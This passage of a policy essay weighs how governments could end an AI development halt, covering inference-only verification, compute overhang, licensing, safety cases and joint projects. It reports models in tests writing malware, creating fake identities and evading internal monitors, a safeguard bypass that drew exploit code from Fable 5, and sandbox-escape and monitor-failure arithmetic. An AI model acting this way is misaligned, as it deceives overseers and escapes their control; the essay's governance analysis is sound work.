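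AISI's tests of Astra suggest what such a model could do if it escaped control. Forkast reports that in simulations the model wrote malicious code, created fake identities and placed malware in software repositories. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers tell it to. The company now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers. This at least partly addresses loss of control, but it doesn't remove the model's hazardous capabilities.

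Removal would help more, since a model that could not hack would find it harder to escape. But developers are least able to remove the abilities that matter most for loss of control, such as hacking, deception and AI research. Removing knowledge of virology would limit the harm an uncontrolled model could do in that one field but leave it most of its other options.

Whether the weights are public matters almost as much as the reason for the halt. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can combine several safeguards, fix a bypass or withdraw the model. Once anyone can download the weights, server-side filters and customer vetting no longer apply, and users can train refusals away. Filtered training data is the safeguard most likely to survive, and inspectors could test it by trying to teach the model the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that resistance to many kinds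 of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, which a developer could use in a safety case. But their attack took only 17 hours of computing, and nobody can withdraw a published model if a stronger attack succeeds later. A government should therefore allow public weights only for models whose risks would be tolerable even if somebody restored what the filter had kept out.

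## Should deployment be freed before training, or training before deployment?

A government that lets general models return has to choose whether to allow deployment or training first. It could allow deployment first, so that companies can run and sell their existing models while new training stays stopped. Or it could allow training first, under guard, and keep new models off the market until inspectors are satisfied with them.

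The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts deployment first by never stopping it. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* likewise keeps inference running while training stops. In practice, governments have done the reverse. Orders issued by Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026 each led a developer to withdraw a model from users, but neither order appears to have stopped the developer from training.

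### The case for freeing deployment first

If deployment resumes first, the public gets back models that developers, testers and customers already know. Some have serious faults, but the limit on training keeps developers from adding stronger, less familiar ones. People regain translation, programming help and medical information without waiting for anyone to solve alignment, and businesses that depend on these services have less reason to oppose the halt.

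Wider use also reveals problems that earlier tests missed. Before Claude Fable 5 was released on 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Within three days of the release, the government had a report of another way around them. A training limit gives developers time to fix such problems before a stronger model arrives.

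Freeing deployment before training has three drawbacks. Companies can spend their revenue from inference on chips that will also train models once the limit ends. Developers can train their next models on the text that inference produces, including solutions to hard problems. Inspectors must also be able to tell whether chips are running a model or training one, because the same chips can do both.

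### How inference-only verification would work

Inference-only verification is meant to let a data centre keep serving customers while it proves that it trains nothing. During inference, the chips read a model's weights without changing them. During training, they also calculate how to adjust each weight, store many intermediate results and exchange the adjustments with each other. A full check of a data centre might have four steps:

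1. The operator registers each permitted model and gives inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any weight does.
2. A device records everything that enters and leaves the cluster.
3. Inspectors pick some recorded requests at random, run them again on the registered model, and compare the answers. Rounding differences between chips make this less exact than it sounds.
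4. Inspectors add up the computation that all the recorded requests needed and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time.

The last step has to be very accurate. Suppose a centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips and the recorded requests explain 99% of their capacity. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen such chips would need about two years to reach the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit. The unexplained 1%, equivalent to 100 chips, could therefore reach it in just under four months. Ordinary data centres have far more than 1% of their capacity idle because demand varies during the day, so inspectors would also need proof that chips reported as idle were not in use.

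Research has produced parts of such a system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers the recording step, with a method that monitors the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world without needing a processor that both sides trust. This method produces raw evidence of how the operator used the chips, but somebody else still has to determine whether that use was allowed.

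Other proposals would place verification hardware next to the chip. One is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which could consist of a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that some data centres could have no outside connection and release only short, verifiable statements of compliance. If those statements covered nearly all the significant work in a centre, other states could infer that no large forbidden run had taken place there.

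This technology is not ready for a halt that begins soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that verifying any property of all the inference done with a model is difficult and may require new chips or FlexHEG additions to existing ones. It predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if states need verification soon. Scher and colleagues similarly plan to start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant mechanisms to replace some of the inspectors' visits.

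*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds two methods from nuclear inspections, security cameras and checks of building designs for hidden rooms. These can show that nobody has moved or tampered with a chip, but they reveal little about what the chip is calculating. The paper also warns that developers are getting better at spreading training over many smaller clusters. If thousands of consumer devices could together train a dangerous model, checks on AI chips would miss it.

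### Reinforcement learning looks much like inference

Verification is hardest for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its attempts at each task through inference. Suppose a developer generates 32 attempts at each task and trains only on the best one. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the attempts are equally long, generation takes 64 operations per parameter for every six that training takes, so about 91% of the computation is inference.

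The draft by Scher and colleagues caps further training of older models at 10²³ FLOP. If a rule like this counted only the adjustments to the weights, the developer in this example could use nearly 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, about twelve times the cap. The rule therefore has to state whether generating the attempts counts as training.

Inspectors would catch the usual form of this work fairly easily if they checked the weights. The developer normally updates the model and has the new version make the next attempts, so the hash of the weights keeps changing. But a developer could leave the old model untouched, collect its best answers, and train another model on them somewhere else. The inspected data centre would then be running only real inference on a registered model. A customer could do the same with answers it had bought.

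States could require operators to keep records of large batches of output, explain where they went, and count them towards any training run that uses them. This would work better against a few large developers than against thousands of customers. But training still needs chips, so a strict limit on unmonitored clusters would restrict what anyone could do with the collected output.

### The overhang after a training freeze

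Even if verification works perfectly, a training freeze can build up an overhang. If available computing power doubles every *d* months, a freeze of *T* months multiplies it by 2^(*T*/*d*). For a doubling time of six months and a freeze of 24 months, this gives:

2^(24/6) = 2⁴ = 16

At the restart, a developer could train a model with sixteen times as much computation as before the freeze, or repeat a 160-day training run in ten days. These figures depend heavily on how quickly computing power doubles. If it doubled only once a year, the developer would have only four times as much after the same freeze.

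Better algorithms could enlarge the jump. On the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, two years of algorithmic progress would multiply the sixteenfold increase by nine, giving 144 times as much effective computation.

Freeing deployment first makes continued growth more likely, because companies with customers to serve have a reason to buy chips. Under a complete halt, few would buy chips they could not use.

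Governments could respond by capping chip production. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a cap would probably be easier to enforce than most limits on software. But it would raise the price of the AI services that the halt allows, and it would hurt chip makers, whose governments would have to agree.

Another response is to raise the training limit in steps. Whether this closes the gap depends on what happens to the chips in the meantime. The table shows the result after a 24-month freeze, with "size" meaning the largest permitted training run compared with the largest before the freeze:

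| Chips | Training limit after the freeze | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep doubling every six months | Ends at once | Size jumps to 16 |
| Keep doubling every six months | Doubles every six months | Developers always have 16 times what the limit permits |
| Keep doubling every six months | Doubles every three months | Gap closes after another 24 months, at size 256 |
| Stop growing at the restart | Doubles every six months | Gap closes after another 24 months, at size 16 |
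| Stopped growing when the freeze began | Ends at once | No jump from chips |

Gradual steps work much better if governments also control the supply of chips. Without such control, a cautious schedule never uses up the overhang, and a faster one does so only after permitting very large training runs. While the overhang remains, a developer that broke the rules could still make the whole jump at once.

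Some people also doubt that computing power alone determines the size of the jump. Sixteen times as much computation is four doublings, each of which typically brings a moderate improvement, and developers would have gone through the same four doublings without a freeze. They would also need suitable data and engineers who can manage a run of that size, and after two years without practice they might not have enough of these engineers.

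This reply is partly convincing. The freeze need not make the eventual model more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. But without a freeze, researchers could have studied several models of intermediate strength and corrected mistakes before going further. The overhang is therefore a strong reason to end a training freeze gradually, but a weaker reason to avoid one, especially if safety researchers use the two years well.

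### The case for freeing training first

If training resumes first, researchers can study stronger models before the public depends on them. Some problems appear only as models improve. For example, studying the predecessors of OpenAI's long-running model would not have revealed its persistence. Inspectors would also have more time to test each model, because customers would not be waiting for it. Developers would use new chips as they arrived, so less unused computing power would build up.

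Allowing training before deployment would be reasonably safe only under strict conditions. The developer could train the model in a data centre with no internet connection, let inspectors test it at fixed points, and give few employees access to the weights. The developer would have to pay for all this without income from the new model, so it would probably press for an early release.

A release freeze would also not have prevented the main incidents behind the 2026 pauses, which arose in training and testing. A government that mainly worries about AI acting against its developer's wishes would restart the work in which these failures occurred if it allowed training but froze release.

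### Unreleased models at work inside companies

A company can also benefit from a model it isn't allowed to sell. Its employees can use it to write code, design experiments and prepare training data for the next one. Suppose a company needs 12 months to develop a generation of models, and each generation lets it work 1.5 times as fast on the next. Three generations would then take 12, 8 and about 5 months, or roughly 25 months instead of 36. The real gain may be smaller, because faster programming does not make a training run finish sooner. Still, a release freeze that didn't cover internal use could let the company get well ahead of what outsiders knew was possible.

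Outsiders would have little chance to notice. Academics, journalists and security researchers can test a released model themselves, but they have to rely on the company and its inspectors for information about an unreleased one. The terms of METR's 2026 reviews show how much a company may keep out of the public account.

A government could count internal use as deployment and freeze it too, with an exception for safety work. Inspectors would then struggle to tell which uses qualify, because an employee who asks the model to repair training code may be preparing either a safety experiment or a stronger model. A simpler rule would let only named safety teams use the model and require a record of every session. This would slow some useful work, but inspectors could check whether the rule was being followed.

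Finished models would also accumulate. METR's November report on Anthropic listed three training runs for unreleased models that ended between July and October 2026. At a similar rate, a company would end a two-year release freeze with a large stock of models, each a target for thieves. If every company then released its best model on the same day, the public and testers would face several generations of progress at once. This is an overhang of models instead of chips, and a government could reduce it by approving releases one at a time, weakest first, several months apart.

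### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily limited OpenAI's processing of personal data over privacy concerns. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy, according to IRIS Legal Observations, a European legal bulletin. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that the ban was for "allegedly illicitly harvesting information".

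Within two weeks, the authority set out what would end the suspension. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven of which OpenAI had to complete by 30 April. For example, OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data to train its algorithms, let them object to that use, and ask users in Italy for their age. The other two could follow after the service returned. OpenAI had until 15 May to start a public information campaign and until 31 May to submit a plan for verifying users' ages.

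ChatGPT returned on 28 April, about four weeks after the order. The authority kept investigating the original complaint and did not reach a conclusion until November 2024, a year and a half later, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026, mainly on a procedural point, according to PPC Land.

The April decision does not state whether OpenAI kept training models during the suspension. Several of its measures concern training data, but none orders OpenAI to stop training or to retrain an existing model. A right to object to the use of one's data in training makes little sense unless training continues. The suspension therefore appears to have affected only deployment, and only in one country.

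### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic received the order late on a Friday afternoon. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers that night. Its other models stayed available.

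The government gave more than one reason. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and Anthropic declined to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down until the government strengthened its own defences.

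The other company was Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the bypass revealed little about dangers specific to Fable 5. This is Anthropic's own account, but the company says government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

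The legal basis was also doubtful. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access over the internet, which is how customers use these models. S&P Global (2026) reports that an official later told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

The suspension ended in two stages. On 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, so the version with fewer safeguards returned first, though only to vetted users. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejected harmless programming requests more often.

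*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also promised to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. His announcement referred to a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, but the government had not said in advance what result would be good enough. The Garante had been much clearer about its conditions.

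The published accounts mention no limit on training. One of the training runs in METR's report finished in July, so Anthropic probably continued frontier training during the suspension. The order also restricted internal use in an unusual way, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, but it left American staff free to use them for any kind of research.

### Which order is easier to reverse and to verify

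Deployment is easier to reverse than training, which favours freeing it first, at least for models whose weights are not public. The Fable 5 case shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If a deployed model proves more dangerous than expected, a government can have it switched off within hours. But if training resumes first and produces a dangerous model, somebody may copy the weights before the developer deletes them.

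A release freeze, however, is much easier to verify than a training limit. Anyone can see whether a company is selling a new model, but checking a training limit requires inspectors to account for nearly every chip. A government that freed deployment everywhere before it could verify that chips were being used only for inference might also allow secret training, and would then have the disadvantages of both orders.

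The reason for the halt also affects the choice. If people were misusing a released model, redeploying it first would restore the original danger, while training under tight security might help developers build better safeguards. If the concern was loss of control, new training is the more dangerous step.

For a halt of that kind, the most defensible course is to allow inference first, but only for hosted models with a good record and only in data centres where inspectors already have access. Small training runs for safety research could follow once enforceable rules govern who may use the resulting models inside the company. Large runs should wait until inspectors can reliably tell inference from training and governments have decided how to deal with the accumulated chips.

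## Could development resume only in licensed companies or a joint international project?

Once governments allow large training runs again, they have to decide who may carry them out. They could license individual companies, let many developers train under common supervision, or reserve the work for one project that several states run together.

| | Licensed companies | Many supervised developers | One joint project |
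|---|---|---|---|
| Who may train | Companies with a licence | Companies that work in monitored data centres | Only the project |
| Who inspects | A national regulator and approved evaluators | Auditors from rival states, and the public | The member states |
| Who owns the results | The company | Companies run the models, but nearly all research is public | The member states jointly |
| What stays forbidden | Frontier training without a licence | Training outside the monitored sites or above a shared ceiling | All other advanced AI development |

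### Licences for developers and licences for runs

A licence can cover a developer or a single training run. With a developer licence, a regulator checks a company's security, monitoring and management, and the company can then train any model up to some limit. Bank supervisors similarly approve a bank but not each loan. A run licence is closer to the approval of a drug trial, where officials read the plan for each trial before it starts. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses run licences for its monitored band, and Japan similarly restarted its nuclear reactors one at a time after the Fukushima accident.

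Licensing a developer is quicker than licensing each training run, but the regulator has to approve the company without knowing what it will build. The regulator learns more by licensing each run, but then needs to define where a run ends. Otherwise, a company could get approval for a modest run and then add reinforcement learning to the finished model for months. A run licence would therefore need a compute budget that includes later training, and it should lapse if the company changes its methods substantially. Runs that go beyond the existing frontier probably need both kinds of licence.

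In autumn 2026 American companies were already proposing parts of such a system, though they differed on who would have to prove what. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft bill that Anthropic showed members of Congress. Under it, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

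Under that rule, the government has to show that a model is dangerous. A licence shifts the burden of proof to the company, which is not allowed to start a training run unless it can show the run is safe. Licensing suits the end of a halt better, because officials could hardly prove that a model nobody has trained yet would cause an imminent catastrophe.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) came closer to licensing. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei wants Congress to require risk assessments for internal training as well as for release, with tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. The authorities could block training if a model's capabilities passed a threshold without a matching improvement in safeguards. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he still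 rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

Hours later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's report on the proposal notes that they did not specify how anyone would enforce this. Their main suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Since much recent progress has come from post-training, a licence based on perplexity alone would miss many important training runs.

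### A safety case for a training run

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as arguments for deploying a system. A licence to train needs a slightly different argument, because there is no finished system to test when a run starts. The developer has to argue that the training process will stay safe whatever capabilities the model develops.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways a developer can argue that an AI will not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is hard to claim for a frontier training run, whose purpose is to produce new abilities, and trustworthiness is hard to show while training is still changing the model. For now, developers have to rely mostly on the argument that controls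 would stop the AI.

OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning, published on 29 September 2026, reflect this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups them under alignment training, containment and monitoring. A licensing authority could turn them into claims that the developer must support:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Training does not reward cheating | AI and human reviews of the training data; graders that penalise attempts to exploit a test |
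| The model is not learning to hide its intentions | Automated graders never see its written reasoning; the developer tracks how often it recognises a test and sets a level that blocks the run |
| The model cannot get out | Partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox, the surrounding infrastructure and every service it can reach |
| If it tries, the run stops | A live monitor that misses little, an employee on call and an automatic pause |
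| Investigators can reconstruct what happened | Transcripts in storage that nobody can alter |

Nine days earlier, a run at OpenAI had continued for hours after the monitor raised the alarm. That failure shows why the developer must support every claim in a safety case. A safety case limited to how well the monitor detected misbehaviour would have been accurate but misleading, because the alarm did not promptly stop the run.

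Multiplying the safeguards together can also mislead. Suppose a model gets out of its sandbox in 1% of runs, the monitor misses 10% of escapes, and the stop fails in 5% of the cases the monitor catches. The chance of an escape that nobody stops is:

0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.00145

If the safeguards fail independently, they would all fail in about 1 in 690 runs. But a model that can break out of a sandbox is probably also good at evading monitors. If the monitor missed half of the escapes, all the safeguards would fail in about 1 in 190 runs. An authority should therefore ask for tests in which the same capable model attacks all the safeguards together.

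OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The guidelines also leave out deployment, including internal use. A licence would require evidence on deployment, on how the company will protect the weights from theft, and on what it will do with the finished model.

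At present, an AI company approves its own safety evidence. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A licence would also require approval from someone outside the company.

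### What embedded evaluators could add

An authority that only reads a safety case depends on the developer's description of its own systems. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By the end of November, Anthropic was working with such evaluators, according to InfoCom. The review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research, described earlier, tried out this kind of access.

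A METR employee explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* how outside review works without that access. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but could not ask for a detailed description of the company's training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them.

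Embedded evaluators can find problems that nobody thought to ask about. If a company claims in its safety case that it monitors every job, the evaluators can pick a job and check whether it is monitored. They can see whether staff routinely dismiss alarms, and they can hear from engineers who disagree with the official account.

Access alone does not let evaluators stop dangerous work, and evaluators who depend on the company's goodwill may become reluctant to criticize it. Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A company could still decline to rehire a strict evaluator, so it would be better for the regulator to assign evaluators and collect the fees. The draft would also give evaluators up to 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. That may be acceptable for a model awaiting release,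 but a training run can go wrong in minutes, so evaluators in a licensed company should be able to pause a run themselves.

### Plan A: many developers under one ceiling

The most detailed plan for letting many developers resume is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled "Plan A". The group makes forecasts and is led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation but also tries to predict what would follow if the United States adopted it.

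In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They tell the few companies that design and produce advanced chips to supply only licensed customers, and they trace existing chips through sales records. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors expect this tracing to find 98.5% of them. Both countries move the chips to declared data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. For about six months in 2029, large-scale AI research stops while existing models keep running.

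Training then resumes in separate research data centres, while other data centres only run approved models for customers. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes the research centres in detail. Several companies share a campus, where each owns and operates its own buildings, and American and Chinese auditors make sure that each company records what it does. The public can see almost everything in the research centres on request, including code, experiments and the AIs' written reasoning. The weights and some of the data stay sealed, even from the companies' own researchers. Anyone can buy computing time in the research centres and experiment on partly trained models.

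The research centres may send out only about one megabyte per second, mainly to prevent anyone from smuggling out a model. Alexander writes that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, which is true only if a thief can use very little of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two million megabytes. A thief could send that out in 23 days using the full connection, or in about 21 years using only 0.3% of it. The protection therefore depends on somebody noticing unusual traffic, which is plausible because the centres copy everything they send out to a public database.

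From the early 2030s, the two governments raise a ceiling on AI capability together, at the same rate. Existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train models up to the ceiling and offer them worldwide. Dozens of companies eventually catch up with the frontier.

In 2035 the governments hold the ceiling on AI capabilities at about the level of the best human experts. According to the plan, people could still control such AIs even if some were misaligned, by confining them to guarded data centres and having AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Those methods would fail against superintelligence, so the world first uses huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes on an interview about the plan, point out that the hold would hardly feel like one. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs, and the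 government pays everyone a dividend from the new wealth.

Development beyond this level restarts in 2040, after people have become confident enough in the AIs to give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the hold can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment by then. Kokotajlo expects that in reality they will not solve it in time.

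The authors don't propose simply keeping the 2029 halt, partly because they expect any such agreement to break down eventually. They also worry about the 1.5% of chips that nobody finds, or 15,000 out of every million. Scher and colleagues estimate that 15,000 H100s could reach their 10²⁴ FLOP limit in less than a day. Alexander reports that the authors still expect a secret project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which gives the deal time to work, though not indefinitely.

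### Objections to Plan A and the authors' replies

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to permit. In one episode, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators accept these models but American regulators want to ban them, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree on a ban. The essay argues that states sign agreements to get something more predictable than this kind of bargaining.

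One of the scenario's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He added that even bargaining over published research would be a significant improvement on the present. That is probably true, but the plan still has no agreed rule for raising the ceiling. This is a serious gap because the ceiling determines how much work resumes.

The essay also questions whether China would see a need for the deal. The scenario assumes that China is behind and fears falling further behind, but an American lead of perhaps eight months may not last or seem decisive to Chinese leaders. The author conceded that this would weaken the argument for Chinese participation, but thought it would also give the United States more reason to want a deal.

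Privacy is another concern, because inspectors need physical access to the computing hardware, so governments could read much of what people ask AIs. The essay reports that the scenario allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalent chips to run with no promise to delete users' data, but only 100,000 with a full promise. The author replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that Plan A would still work with much more private use. The second reply is more useful because it suggests that governments could allow more private use without giving up the rest of the plan.

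Publishing almost all research also has drawbacks. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* roughly estimates that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak to secret projects. That would fall to 47% if auditors released only edited reports, and to 14% if researchers had to stay inside the secure site. The plan still favors publication because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. It acknowledges that companies might avoid safety research with embarrassing results, and that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan.

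Some people would prefer to keep the halt. A commenter quoted in *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* finds it abhorrent to hand control to AI in little over a decade. According to the scenario, which favors resuming development, a continued halt would be better if the deal were stable and stronger AIs contributed little to safety research.

### A single project that replaces the competitors

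In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Narrow systems would remain legal outside it. MAGIC would prioritize safety, keep its work highly secure and share the benefits among its members. They deliberately left aside whether states would agree to the proposal and what laws states would need to enforce the moratorium. Finke considers such a project a possible condition for relaxing the halt.

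People often describe a joint project as a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that twelve states founded in 1954. CERN shows that countries can share equipment too expensive for most of them alone. But it has no monopoly on building accelerators. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, whereas MAGIC would have to keep many of its results secret.

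The phrase can also refer to a project meant to widen access to AI development rather than restrict it. In February 2025 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a planned €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres to CERN. The fund is meant to help more European scientists and companies train advanced models.

In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested a different model, the international satellite organisation Intelsat. It began in 1964 with an American company holding about 61% of the shares, and the American share later fell. An AI project with a similar structure might attract the United States, which could lead at first without excluding its partners. The partners would have to trust that the American share would fall, which is harder when the product might give its owner a lasting military advantage.

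Other proposals from 2025 focus on running a central project safely. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) would require reports at regular intervals, at set computation thresholds and whenever dangerous abilities appear. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and employees would have protected ways to dissent. The project would also keep assessing whether it was on track to control systems smarter than people, and could abandon rapid development if it was not. A single company could adopt most of these rules, but they matter more in a project without competitors, because nobody outside it could show that a safer approach works.

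*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers a national project instead, and treats competition with China as a reason for speed. It proposes safeguards similar to the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. Such a project might end the race between American companies but would probably intensify the one with China.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

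Governments have seriously considered an exclusive international project once before. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by a group of American advisers, proposed an international authority for atomic energy that would permit work selectively, much as MAGIC would. The authority would own and run "dangerous" activities, such as mining uranium and producing plutonium, while countries and companies could carry out "safe" ones under licence, such as using radioactive material in medicine.

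The advisers considered leaving the dangerous work to individual countries and sending inspectors, but thought this would fail. Rival states would be doing nearly everything needed for a bomb, and inspectors would have to judge their intentions. If only the authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a clear violation. The authority would also do research, so its staff would know as much as the people they inspected. The report proposed spreading the plants across several countries, so that no state could gain a great advantage by seizing those on its own territory.

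Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added a provision that no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system worked. The Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones first, with controls later, and it refused to give up its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

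The plan may have had little chance whatever its details, because the Soviet Union was already building a bomb and neither side trusted the other. But the disagreement over which step should come first would return with AI. A country in the lead would want inspections before it gave up its advantage, and a country behind would suspect that the leader meant to keep it for good. Chips also differ from uranium because millions are already in commercial use, so a joint AI project would have to take over an existing industry.

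### Who gains power, and who could steal it

A single joint project concentrates power more than the other designs, because whoever controls it controls the only frontier models. Voting rules help, but the project's staff would use the models before the members' governments fully understood them. Licensing keeps several companies in competition but gives considerable power to the officials who grant licences. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, criticised Amodei's essay for dealing at length with aligning AI but not with aligning the officials who could switch it off. Courts and published criteria would limit the officials' power, provided the regulator had to explain each refusal.

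Plan A does better here, at least in principle. Dozens of companies would have similar models, and published training records would make it much harder to build in a secret loyalty. But these protections depend on the governments that run the scheme. One commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments able to carry out Plan A could instead choose a version without the protections for the public.

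The risk of theft favors having fewer sites. If five licensed companies each had an independent 5% chance per year of losing their weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project with the same security would have a 5% chance. But every serious spy service would target it, and a thief would get the world's best model instead of one of several. Secrecy also failed in the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Plan A largely accepts that algorithms will leak and concentrates on protecting the weights, which seems realistic because a researcher can remember an idea but not a trillion weights.

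### Incumbents and countries left outside

Licensing is the design most likely to favour the leading companies. They have trained frontier models before, so they can produce the evidence that a safety case needs, and they can afford the lawyers. Le Pogam makes this criticism of Amodei's proposals. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that the company also wants binding rules. Its support will not reassure critics who suspect that the leading companies want to keep others out.

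The charge is weaker against rules that apply only to frontier companies, because smaller competitors are exempt until they catch up. It is much stronger after a halt, when newcomers are not allowed to train a frontier model without a licence. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing the standard, offering test facilities that newcomers can share, and limiting how long each licence lasts. Plan A would go further by opening the research to everyone. The METR employee quoted earlier calls this "a very tall order", because the companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead.

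A national licence gives people in other countries no say and possibly no access. During the suspension of Fable 5, the US government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 before anyone else's. OpenAI has called for common international standards, partly because countries differ in technical capacity, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards could help foreign regulators assess a model, but they would not oblige an American company to supply it abroad.

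Plan A offers other countries access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Alexander describes these countries as observers with less than a real vote, and thinks their participation is not strictly necessary. They might resent that, but many would still gain more than under national licensing. MAGIC shares its benefits only among members, so a country that stayed out would face the moratorium without the compensation. The fairest arrangement would let any country, including those with no AI industry, join on the same terms.

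### Does exclusive permission stop a race?

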